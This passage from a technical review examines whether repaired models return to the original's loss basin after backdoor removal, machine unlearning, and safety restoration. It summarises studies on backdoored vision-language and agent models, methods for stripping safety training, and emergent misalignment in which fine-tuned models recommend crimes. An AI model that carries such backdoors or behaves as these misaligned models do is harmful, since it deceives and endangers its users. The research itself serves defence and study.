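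Here the backdoor error is low at both ends of the curve and high in between. Training on clean images keeps ordinary accuracy high along the curve but does not preserve the backdoor.

But a defender usually has only one backdoored model, so Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a copy on clean images and joining the original to it with a curve. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found that this often fails because the copy is still in the same basin and the backdoor survives along the curve. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the method reduced the BadNet attack's success rate to 7.62% but left the Blended attack at 99.01% and SSBA at 92.06%.

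Peng and colleagues solved this by reordering the hidden units of a copy so that they matched the original's as badly as possible. The reordered copy still has the backdoor but is in a different basin. They trained a curve between the two on clean images and took a model from partway along it. They then put its units back into the original's order and trained a second curve to recover accuracy. After three rounds, the success rate of the Blended attack fell to 10.53% and that of SSBA to 2.18%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points. These figures were measured right after the repair, when the standard methods that Min and colleagues tested also looked successful.

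### Backdoors in language models

Later work on language models has focused more on the directions in which a backdoor changes the weights than on basins. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images or answer questions about them. In their main experiments, an attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, a small component that passes image information to the language model. Unlike the CIFAR-10 classifiers, these models have a clean original version, because the adapter's weights from before the attack are public.

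Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of weight change in a backdoored adapter with those from harmless fine-tuning. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most were within 30 degrees of a harmless direction, but at least one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing such outlying directions reduced backdoor success to 0% for all six backdoors tested, on both this model and Qwen3-VL-8B. A defender can find these directions by briefly fine-tuning the public weights on 64 clean examples for comparison, without a clean version of the fine-tuned model. But continuing to fine-tune the backdoored LLaVA adapter on 1,000 clean examples left a BadNet backdoor's success rate at 98.44%.

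In a relearning test on LLaVA, models cleaned by two pruning methods regained high backdoor success with as few as 50 poisoned examples. The model repaired by removing the suspect directions relearned the backdoor much more slowly. The test did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it doesn't show how close this repair came to removing the backdoor completely.

These results suggest that a cleaned model need not move far from the backdoored one if it moves in the right direction. For BadNet, the removed directions accounted for only 3.4% of the squared size of the weight change, so the repair moved the adapter about 18% (the square root of 0.034) as far as the attacker's fine-tuning had. Removing the same number of harmless directions moved the weights about twice as far as the repair did but left backdoor success at 83.79%.

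*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a single direction can also represent a backdoor in text-only language models. However, this direction overlaps with those involved in refusing harmful requests, so removing it made the models less safe. The paper's method instead edits the weights layer by layer while protecting the refusal directions. Like the most durable repair of the image classifiers, it needs information about the trigger.

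A defender without that information can try planting a second, known backdoor and then training it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to use software tools (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived.

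Huang and colleagues also examined which words the model's internal activity made most likely at each layer. In one example, the repaired model behaved normally despite the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top candidates in the middle layers, so the model apparently still detected the trigger. That could make the backdoor easier to relearn, but we can't tell from internal activity alone whether the weights have left the backdoored model's basin.

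## Do models made to forget data leave the basin of the model that knew it?

Sometimes a model needs correcting because of what it learned from particular training data, such as private letters, a copyrighted book or instructions for a cyberattack. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of that data, the forget set, while preserving what the model learned from the remaining data, the retain set. The surest method is to train a new model on the retain set alone. Researchers judge quicker methods against this model because it was not trained on the forget set. But retraining takes about as much computation as the first training run, so developers usually adjust the existing weights instead.

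Papers on unlearning often call the model trained on all the data the "original". For questions about repair, "full-data model" is a less confusing name, because this model already contains the unwanted knowledge and so counts as the corrupted one. Like a classifier poisoned from the start, it has no earlier uncorrupted version, but a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data can serve as a control.

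In the main study of image classifiers, the models that most easily recovered forgotten images had stayed close to the full-data model, apparently in its basin, while more resistant models had moved further away. Later work on language models suggests that the direction a model moves matters more than the distance.

### Forgotten images that came back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 of them (the forget set). They compared several methods. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the full-data model, Circuit Breakers does the same to the model's internal activity, and random relabelling trains the model on the forget set with random labels. After up to 100 passes of unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for ten passes on the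 other training images, sometimes adding 10 or 100 from the forget set. They then tested each model on forget-set images left out of the fine-tuning.

When the forget set consisted of unusual aeroplanes, these methods lowered accuracy on it to around 50%, close to the retrained model's score. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%, but left the retrained model near 50%. The retained images therefore didn't contain enough information to identify the forgotten ones, so the recovery must have depended on traces left in the unlearned weights.

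The experiment works only with unusual images. A classifier can recognise a typical aeroplane it has never seen, so the retrained model scores almost 100% on typical images before any relearning. This means that a high score from an unlearned model on those images would not show that it had retained information about them. A random selection has the same problem because most images are typical. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose the images that networks classify least consistently, according to published scores.

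*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows that a relearning test can mislead without a control. A handwritten-digit classifier retrained without the forget set got none of the corresponding test images right. Refitting only its last layer on all classes raised its score to 95.3%. A classifier that had forgotten through fine-tuning reached 97.7% on the same test, only slightly above this control, so almost all of its apparent recovery was new learning.

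A simple privacy test called membership inference missed the traces in the aeroplane experiment. The test uses a model's loss to guess whether an image was in its training data. Although SCRUB was one of the easiest methods to reverse, Siddiqui and colleagues found that the test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB's model and 52.2% for the retrained one, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

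The choice of fine-tuning images also affected the recovery. SCRUB's model recovered less when it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10's test images, which were new to it, than on the retain set, which it had already trained on, at least when few or no forgotten images were added.

### Why retained data can bring back the rest

The two-weight landscape from the first section suggests how this could happen. Suppose that the loss on the retain set is (x² − 1)², that the full-data model is at x = −1, and that it recognises the forgotten images only when x is between −1.1 and −0.9. Unlearning moves x to −0.8, where the loss on the retain set is only 0.13. Fine-tuning on the retain set then brings x back to −1, and the model recognises the images again. If unlearning had instead pushed x over the ridge into the other basin, fine-tuning would have led to +1 and the images would have stayed forgotten.

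But suppose recognising the images depends on y, which has no effect on the loss on the retain set. Unlearning can change y and leave x at −1. Fine-tuning on the retain set never changes y back, so the forgetting lasts even though the model is still in the same basin of the retain-set loss. An attacker with some of the forgotten images could still reverse the forgetting, because training on them would change y back.

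Both cases are possible in a large network, so neither distance nor a barrier necessarily predicts how well forgetting lasts. Experiments are needed to show whether they do in practice.

### Distance and barriers as predictors of relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues compared each unlearned classifier with the full-data model by measuring the distance between their weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) and the accuracy along the straight line between the two models.

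The methods that were easiest to reverse (SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling) moved the weights only a short way, and there was no barrier between SCRUB's model and the full-data model. Two methods that were somewhat harder to reverse moved the weights further and produced a barrier. These were catastrophic forgetting, which is fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, and L1 Sparse, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Fine-tuning with no such penalty failed to remove the forget set at all. This fits the earlier results for image classifiers fine-tuned on clean data.

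There was also a barrier between the retrained model and the full-data model, but this is poor evidence that the barrier reflects forgetting. The two models started from the same random weights, and Frankle and colleagues found that ResNets trained separately from the same starting weights usually end up with a barrier between them, even when they train on the same data. A second classifier trained on all 50,000 images might therefore have a similar barrier between it and the full-data model without having forgotten any images.

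Siddiqui and colleagues also averaged the stored batch normalisation statistics along the line instead of recomputing them. This averaging can create a false barrier, so their finding of no barrier for SCRUB is more reliable than their findings of barriers for other models.

They consider distance from the full-data model a more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning than the loss barrier, mainly because of their results with connectivity-based fine-tuning. They adapted Lubana and colleagues' method to raise the loss on both the retain and forget sets at the midpoint of the line between the two models. On CIFAR-10, this produced a larger barrier than the other methods but left the weights relatively close to the full-data model. The resulting model resisted relearning less well than those whose weights had moved furthest.

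On CIFAR-100, however, the same method was substantially resistant. The case for distance over barriers therefore depends heavily on one method's results on one dataset, and Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### Pushing the weights away

Based on these results, Siddiqui and colleagues designed two methods that directly increase the distance from the full-data model. Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. For the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the noise alone moves the model about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66 units. Weight distance regularisation instead trains on the retain set with an extra term that rewards distance from the full-data model.

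Both methods resisted relearning much better than SCRUB or Circuit Breakers on CIFAR-10. Relearning here means ten passes through the retain set, with no forgotten images. The table compares weight distortion with catastrophic forgetting after different amounts of unlearning, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Test accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy after relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
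|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 93.79 | 100.00 | 93.71 | 99.99 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 10 | 92.52 | 94.50 | 93.37 | 99.28 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 88.23 | 41.75 | 92.80 | 66.14 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 84.49 | 43.50 | 90.14 | 61.07 |
| Weight distortion | 10 | 86.27 | 52.75 | 89.86 | 61.38 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 85.97 | 45.75 | 89.64 | 58.59 |

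One pass of weight distortion made the model more resistant to relearning than 100 passes of catastrophic forgetting did. But relearning still raised its forget-set accuracy by 9 to 18 points, while hardly changing the retrained model's, so some traces of the forgotten data probably remained. Weight distortion also lowered test accuracy, to about 86% after 100 passes. Relearning raised it to only about 90%, compared with nearly 94% for the model that catastrophic forgetting had barely altered. Across the methods, the most resistant models tended to have the lowest test accuracy.

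This loss makes the role of distance harder to judge. Noise strong enough to move the weights a long way also erases much of what the model learned, and fine-tuning then restores only what the model can relearn from the retain set. The resistance could come from this erasure rather than from the distance.

Weight distance regularisation was less consistent. It failed on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights as ResNet-18, although Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the ResNet-18 settings without tuning them. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, forget-set accuracy just after unlearning was almost the same for weight distance regularisation (84.42%) and SCRUB (85.71%). Fine-tuning on the retain set then lowered it to 73.87% for weight distance regularisation but raised it to 93.40% for SCRUB. The retrained model scored 63.53% after the same fine-tuning.

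Weight distance regularisation and connectivity-based fine-tuning also made relearning substantially harder when either was applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist tampering, gave no extra protection when used the same way.

### Can distance itself protect a model?

Siddiqui and colleagues do not report aligning hidden units before measuring distances and barriers. This probably matters little for SCRUB, because gentle fine-tuning usually leaves units in place, but alignment might bring the retrained model closer to the full-data model and lower the barrier between them. Distance alone also cannot cause resistance, since a copy of the full-data model with its hidden units reordered can be far away but learn in exactly the same way.

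Some weight changes that preserve a network's output even make it learn faster. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves its output the same but moves the weights a distance of about nine. In a small step of gradient descent, the change in output is proportional to the sum of the two squared weights, which is 2 for the original weights and 100.01 for the new ones. At the same small learning rate, the unit with the new weights would initially learn about 50 times as fast.

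*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to protect privacy. An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning can compare them to work out which examples the developer removed. WARP makes this comparison less informative by moving the unlearned weights while largely preserving the model's predictions. For one unlearning method, it reduced the attacker's score from 0.659 to 0.533, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance can therefore help against an attacker who compares weights, but these experiments did not test whether it helps against one who retrains the model.

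The evidence from language models is mixed. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method, REPO, changed the weights much more than two alternatives did and was more robust to relearning. But the three methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the larger weight change made REPO more robust.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly. Most of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark in which language models learn facts about invented authors and then have to forget some of them. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model can complete an answer given only a little of it.

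They found the same kind of recovery that Siddiqui and colleagues had found in image classifiers. They applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, to a Llama model with about a billion weights. Fine-tuning the model afterward on retained data alone raised its extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412. A control that had never learned the forgotten facts stayed at about 0.06.

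Distance predicted this recovery poorly. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the rise in extraction strength was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. Excluding the models made with Chen and colleagues' own method weakened the correlation to −0.10. In a Llama model with about three billion weights, selective pruning, which switches off units linked to the forget set, moved the weights a distance of 192. NPO, which trains the model away from its old answers, moved them only 1.5. Yet after fine-tuning on both retained and forgotten data, extraction strength rose by 0.257 in the pruned model and 0.198 in the NPO model.

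In a more direct test, they added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-weight model, which moved its weights about 404 units. Its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retained data did not raise this score, but the model had forgotten almost nothing. It would still have counted as robust on a measure based only on distance, or only on the rise after fine-tuning.

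Chen and colleagues propose a measure that considers which weights changed. For each weight W, they compare how active its input is on the forget set (a_f) and on the retain set (a_r):

F = |W| × a_f / a_r  
R = |W| × a_r / a_f  
score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D is the squared change in each weight, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have a similar pattern. So the score is high when unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. The reasoning is similar to that in the example with y. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so fine-tuning on retained data hardly changes a weight whose input is inactive on that data.

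The correlation between this score and recovery was −0.78 across the 30 models, and −0.74 without those made by the paper's own method. But the 30 models came from applying five methods to two models with three sizes of forget set, so they are not 30 independent tests. The score also separates pruning from fine-tuning much better than it ranks the fine-tuning methods against each other.

The method built on this principle sets selected weights to zero. In the Qwen model, it lowered accuracy on the cyberattack questions to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retained data. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, so lasting forgetting again came with a loss of general knowledge.

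### Do unlearned language models share a basin?

Cheng and Amiri's *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* mostly compares unlearned models with each other. The two models in each pair started from the same full-data model but differed in random seed, training procedure or unlearning method. Cheng and Amiri connected them with straight lines and trained curves, and measured the barrier as the rise above the worse endpoint.

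Pairs of unlearned models that differed only in their random seed often had smooth paths between them, with an average maximum barrier of 3.0 on measures of forgetting. The barrier rose to 8.8 when only one model had trained on its examples in a deliberate order (a curriculum), and to 8.1 when one model's optimizer used only the slope of the loss and the other's also used its curvature. It stayed low when both models used a curriculum or both optimizers used curvature. Cheng and Amiri conclude that changing the training procedure can lead unlearning to a different basin. On some classification tasks, however, a trained curve gave a smooth path between models from different procedures where a straight line did not.

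A smooth path can connect two models even when unlearning has gone poorly. The maximum barrier was 18.1 for a one-billion-weight model that had to forget 1% of the data and zero for an eight-billion-weight model that had to forget 10%, but unlearning was also worse in the second case. Two models that have forgotten very little are easy to connect because both remain near their starting point.

In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) train a curve from a full-data image classifier to an unlearned one, lowering the loss on the retain set along the curve and raising it on the forget set. The developer can then choose among models on the curve that balance forgetting and accuracy differently. However, a trained curve is weak evidence that its two ends share a basin.

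Models on the same smooth path can also differ greatly in privacy. Cheng and Amiri used RMU to make a language model forget news articles. Along one curve, recall of the articles' wording and content hardly changed, but a privacy-leak score ranged from −100 to +100. Zero is best, and values far from it suggest that an attacker could tell the articles had been in the training data. The models therefore shared a basin on the recall scores but not on the privacy score.

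Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines from unlearned models to a model trained without the forgotten data. Most of these lines were not smooth on measures of forgetting, even when the two models were about equally useful on other tasks. NPO was the exception. Cheng and Amiri infer that most methods forget through a different mechanism from retraining, but they don't describe aligning the models' units, so some of the barriers may have another cause. The smooth line for NPO does not prove a shared mechanism either.

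On the line from the full-data model to an unlearned one, the model often changed little for much of the way, then forgot abruptly. It usually stopped reproducing the exact text before it lost the underlying knowledge. If the abrupt change comes close to the unlearned end, even a small move back toward the full-data model could restore what the model had forgotten, much as backdoors return partway along the line to a backdoored model.

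In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found another case in which connected models behaved differently. They made Zephyr-7B-β, a seven-billion-weight model, forget hazardous biology using either a full forget set or a small random part of it, called a coreset. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.7% of the test questions correctly. The unlearning method RMU reduced this to 30.5% with the full set and 28.0% with a 5% coreset. Guessing would give 25%. Smaller coresets needed longer training, and a 1% coreset took more than 70 passes.

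The score on these questions stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the coreset model and the full-set model, which Pal and colleagues take as strong evidence that the two share a basin. However, both models scored close to guessing, and a broken model between them would score about the same. Ruling this out would require measuring general ability along the line. Even so, the two models may well be connected, because both were fine-tuned from the same weights.

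The coreset and full-set models did not always stay similar after further training. Pal and colleagues took models that had been unlearned with NPO and fine-tuned them on up to 600 harmless examples, such as school maths problems. In some of these tests, the coreset models relearned the hazardous biology faster and more fully than the full-set models.

### How the two main studies fit together

Siddiqui and colleagues found that some unlearned classifiers remained connected to the full-data model, while Cheng and Amiri found that unlearned language models were often connected to each other. Both results would follow if ordinary unlearning changes the full-data weights fairly little. Both studies also found barriers around models trained without the forget set. These findings are compatible too, although one study compared such a model with the full-data model and the other with unlearned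 models.

The studies seem to disagree about whether sharing a basin makes relearning easier. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers were easily reversed, and they had stayed near the full-data model, which still had the knowledge. But when Cheng and Amiri averaged several unlearned language models from one smooth path, the averaged model was harder to reverse by fine-tuning on Wikipedia text than a model unlearned with NPO alone. The results may differ because different models share the basin in each study. A connection to the full-data model could provide a route back to the knowledge. If two unlearned models are connected, that shows only that the models on the path between them have also forgotten, and both could still be close to the full-data model or far from it.

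Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy on particular images along straight lines, while Cheng and Amiri scored recalled text and answers to questions, often along trained curves. A language model can stop reciting a passage but still answer questions about it, so a path that shows no barrier on one score may show one on another.

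## Do language models that lose their safety training return to the same region when it is restored?

A chat model that has lost its safety training usually has a sound earlier version to return to, unlike most of the backdoored classifiers and the models that had to forget data. Corrective fine-tuning often restores its refusals within a few dozen steps, but restored models can still carry traces of the damage. We don't yet know whether their weights return to the original's basin, because the experiments mostly compare the models' behavior and rarely measure the loss between their weights.

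### The safety basin

Sheng Yun Peng and colleagues introduced the concept of a safety basin in 2024, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* defines it as the connected region around a safety-trained model where the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, stays below a chosen threshold. The boundary therefore depends on attack success rate rather than loss. Researchers map the basin by shifting one model's weights in random directions rather than by interpolating between two models.

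The VISAGE score, from the same work, summarises the size of the basin:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], with α drawn evenly between −a and a

S(α) is the attack success rate, in percent, after a shift of size α in a random direction. The average covers many directions and leaves out points where S reaches 100. A model that answers no harmful requests up to half the maximum shift and 80% of them beyond it scores 60, the average of 100 and 20. A model that answers 40% of harmful requests at every point also scores 60, so the score does not separate a basin's width from its depth.

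Fine-tuning on harmless data can shrink the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions lowered its VISAGE score from 78.5 to 57.0 and raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%. But each score measures only the area around one model's weights, so an original and a restored model could both have high scores and still be separated by a region of unsafe weights.

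### Losing safety without losing ability

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, mapped basins for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge by shifting the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights and testing each ability. When they shifted the weights in random directions, the scores hardly changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score intact when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Across seven billion weights, that is a total shift of more than 800 units.

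In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general ability, so random noise was no more dangerous to safety than to general ability. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower. But Chen and colleagues also trained a shift to do as much damage as possible, and found directions in which every ability collapses at the smallest shift tested.

Fine-tuning moves a model in directions between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and followed the straight line from the original weights towards each:

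- **Similar data.** Towards the developer's own long-context version, the scores behaved much as they did in random directions.
- **Ordinary instructions.** Towards a model fine-tuned for one pass on a public instruction dataset, the basins were narrower and their edges sharper.
- **Harmful requests.** Towards a model fine-tuned for only ten steps on harmful requests and compliant answers, safety collapsed quickly, but mathematics, coding and general scores held up.

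The model trained on harmful requests had left the safety basin but remained in the basins for its other abilities. Safety falls along the line from the original model to this one, but as with the backdoored classifiers, this is not evidence of a barrier, because the line ends at a corrupted model. The steady scores on other tasks are more informative, and they suggest that the two models share a basin for ordinary abilities. Longer harmful training might give a different result.

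The flat floors and sharp edges come partly from scoring each answer as right or wrong. If a model is much more likely to begin with a refusal than with anything else, most of that lead can disappear before its answer changes. When Chen and colleagues used the probability of the answer instead, the landscape was smooth. They argue that scoring explains only part of the shape, because models inside a basin often worded their answers differently and still reached the right result.

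They also proved that a wider basin limits how much any fine-tuning can harm a model, provided the user adds random noise to its weights. If the noisy original has an average safety score of p and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the average score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose. With their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it keeps the score above 0.5 only if d is less than about 0.004. By comparison, the gentlest unlearning method in the previous section moved a smaller model by 1.5. The theorem therefore says almost nothing about fine-tuning of a realistic size.

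### Does the damage reverse the safety training?

If harmful fine-tuning simply undid safety training, the corrupted model would move back towards the base model, the version before that training. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned Llama-2-7B from those of the safety-trained version to get an "alignment direction", then fine-tuned the model on 10 to 500 harmful examples. A full reversal would give a cosine similarity of −1 between the fine-tuning direction and the alignment direction. The average was 0.0006, so almost none of the movement was along the line back to the base model.

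Yang and colleagues found that safety survived large shifts along the alignment direction but not along the harmful one. They conclude that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous. But in a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is also perpendicular to it, and safety usually survives random shifts. Only particular directions must be dangerous, and knowing that they are perpendicular to the alignment direction does little to identify them.

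A model's outputs can still drift back towards the pretrained model's, even if its weights have moved somewhere new. In experiments on Qwen, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compared fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients with fine-tuning on examples with moderate ones. Each model's output probabilities were compared with those of the pretrained and safety-trained models using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The model trained on large-gradient examples was closer to the pretrained model (0.14 against 0.18) and further from the safety-trained one (0.25 against 0.17). Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, whereas the safety-trained model tends to give long ones.

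### How harmless training can reach unsafe weights

Moving a model's weights in a random direction mostly leaves its safety intact, so it is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning so often weakens refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends training towards a few sensitive directions. Training may start at right angles to these directions, but the slope changes as the weights move. They define the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter a model's output probabilities.

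A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can harm safety even when its first step does not. Suppose weight x matters for the new task, weight y matters for safety, and both start at 0. Near that point, the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, and the safety loss is ½λy². The fine-tuning loss initially slopes only in the x direction, so a check of the first step would find no threat to safety. But once x has grown, the loss also slopes in the y direction, by −cx. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

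Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. One assumption is that the original model is already optimal on the safety data. If the first step has a component in a sensitive direction, as it probably would with harmful data, the loss grows with t² instead, which does more damage at the start. The fourth-power law is therefore a better explanation for safety that seems intact at first and then fails than for the collapse after ten harmful steps.

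Springer and colleagues' experiments support only part of their theory. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and scored how much each change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, risky financial advice and bad medical advice produced high overlap, as did openly harmful data, while most of the harmless datasets produced low overlap. With LoRA, the score did not clearly predict harm. The score also measures only where training ended, so it can't show that curvature bent the path. Testing that would require second-order calculations that they consider too computationally demanding.

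If this account is right, a repair needs to reverse the change in y but can leave x unchanged. The restored model would then refuse harmful requests again without returning to its original weights. Whether a loss barrier separated the restored model from the original would depend on how the loss changes along x.

### Misbehaviour that a few examples suppress

Training a model on a narrow subject can damage its behaviour far outside that subject. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, may start recommending crimes to people who ask for ways to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They measured how often the model's responses to 44 prompts showed malicious intent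 or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the rate was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, it was 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The model repaired with health advice also ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the same subject more effectively reverses what the model learned. This fits the earlier comparison between GPT-2's restored circuits and the image classifiers that kept their shortcuts, since health advice does not contradict a habit of writing insecure code.

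A model can also change internally while its misbehaviour score stays near zero. Wang and colleagues identified a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona", and steering a model along it caused misbehaviour. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, activity in this direction rose substantially, but the misbehaviour score was still 0%.

*An Emergent Mirage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. One sequence went from risky to safe to risky answers, and another started with safe ones. Before response lengths were matched, 40 safe examples removed most of the misbehaviour, and a second round of risky answers failed to bring it back. Much of this came from the difference in length mentioned earlier. With matched lengths, the model could go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and repair.

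This result comes from one model and does not overturn the OpenAI finding, which used different data. But it means that the number of steps a repair takes is a poor measure of how deep the damage was, unless the good and bad examples differ only in content.

The same study also tracked the direction in which the weights moved during LoRA training. It compared each stretch of five steps with the next to show whether training was going straight or turning back. In one configuration, the path turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but behaviour did not change with it, and in later phases the measure had many peaks unrelated to behaviour. Even a clear signal would show only how sharply the path turned. Determining whether the model had returned to an earlier place would have required comparing the weights at the ends of the phases.

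### What earlier training leaves behind

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested whether models that behave alike also respond alike to further training. They took base models that had learned to follow instructions and trained them on safe answers, then on unsafe answers to reverse the effect, and then on the safe answers again. These three rounds of training correspond to an original, a corrupted and a restored model. Before the last round, they selected the corrupted models whose safety scores were closest to the score from before any safety training.

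Models with longer initial safety training became safe again faster, although all started the last stage with similar scores. Similarly, the longer a model had trained on data that caused emergent misalignment, the faster its misbehaviour returned after a harmless repair, sometimes within a few steps. The similar scores did not reveal this difference in the weights, much as low backdoor success did not reveal one in the cleaned image classifiers.

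Fast relearning does not require a shared basin, although weights that had stayed near their earlier region would explain the finding. The ReLU unit in the previous section learned about 50 times as fast after a rescaling that left its output unchanged. A trace of earlier training could therefore make a model quicker to change without keeping it close to its old weights.

Huang and colleagues explain the reversals with a theory about the model's output probabilities. They divide the effect of a training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which opposes the model's current tendency. In the simplest version of the theory,

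rebound = −P(safe) × Σ pᵢ² + P(unsafe) × Σ qⱼ²

where pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities of each possible next word when the answer will turn out safe or unsafe. If a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and always starts them with the same word, the first term is −0.9. If it chooses evenly among ten opening words, the term is only −0.09. Narrow safety training should therefore be easier to reverse.

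To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. At matched levels of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions. This result is consistent with the theory, but the experiment doesn't measure the forces the theory describes. The theory also assumes that the effect of training on one example on another stays fairly stable, which is most plausible when the weights haven't moved far. Huang and colleagues suggest that making safety last probably requires conditions outside those the theory describes.

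The training method also influences what a repair can undo. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for removing and restoring safety training. ORPO, which trains a model both to imitate one answer and to prefer it to another, was the most effective at removing safety. DPO, which uses only the preference between two answers, was generally the best at restoring it, although it noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Gemma 2 resisted every removal method except ORPO, and some attempts to realign the versions that had resisted removal made them less safe.

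Zhang and colleagues examined which words Gemma 2's layers favoured in response to one harmful question. After the unsuccessful LoRA attack, words of apology still dominated the later layers, as in the original model. DPO weakened them, and ORPO replaced them with words related to the harmful request. Repair might therefore have more of the original mechanism to build on after DPO than after ORPO, although a single question is weak evidence.

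Zhang and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 through five rounds of removal and restoration with ORPO. Over the rounds, the model was less unsafe after removal than it had been in earlier rounds and more unsafe after restoration, and its general ability declined modestly. It did not repeat the same cycle, at least in its behaviour. This is compatible with the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues observed, because they measured how quickly a model changed from a matched starting score, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured its scores at the end of each round. A model could change faster at first and still end up less safe.

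### Similar losses do not show a shared basin

The strongest claim of a geometric return comes from *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, which made the models answer many more harmful requests. Their repair raises the loss on harmful text while trying to keep the loss on Dolly within 0.1 of its value after fine-tuning. The update is roughly

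Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

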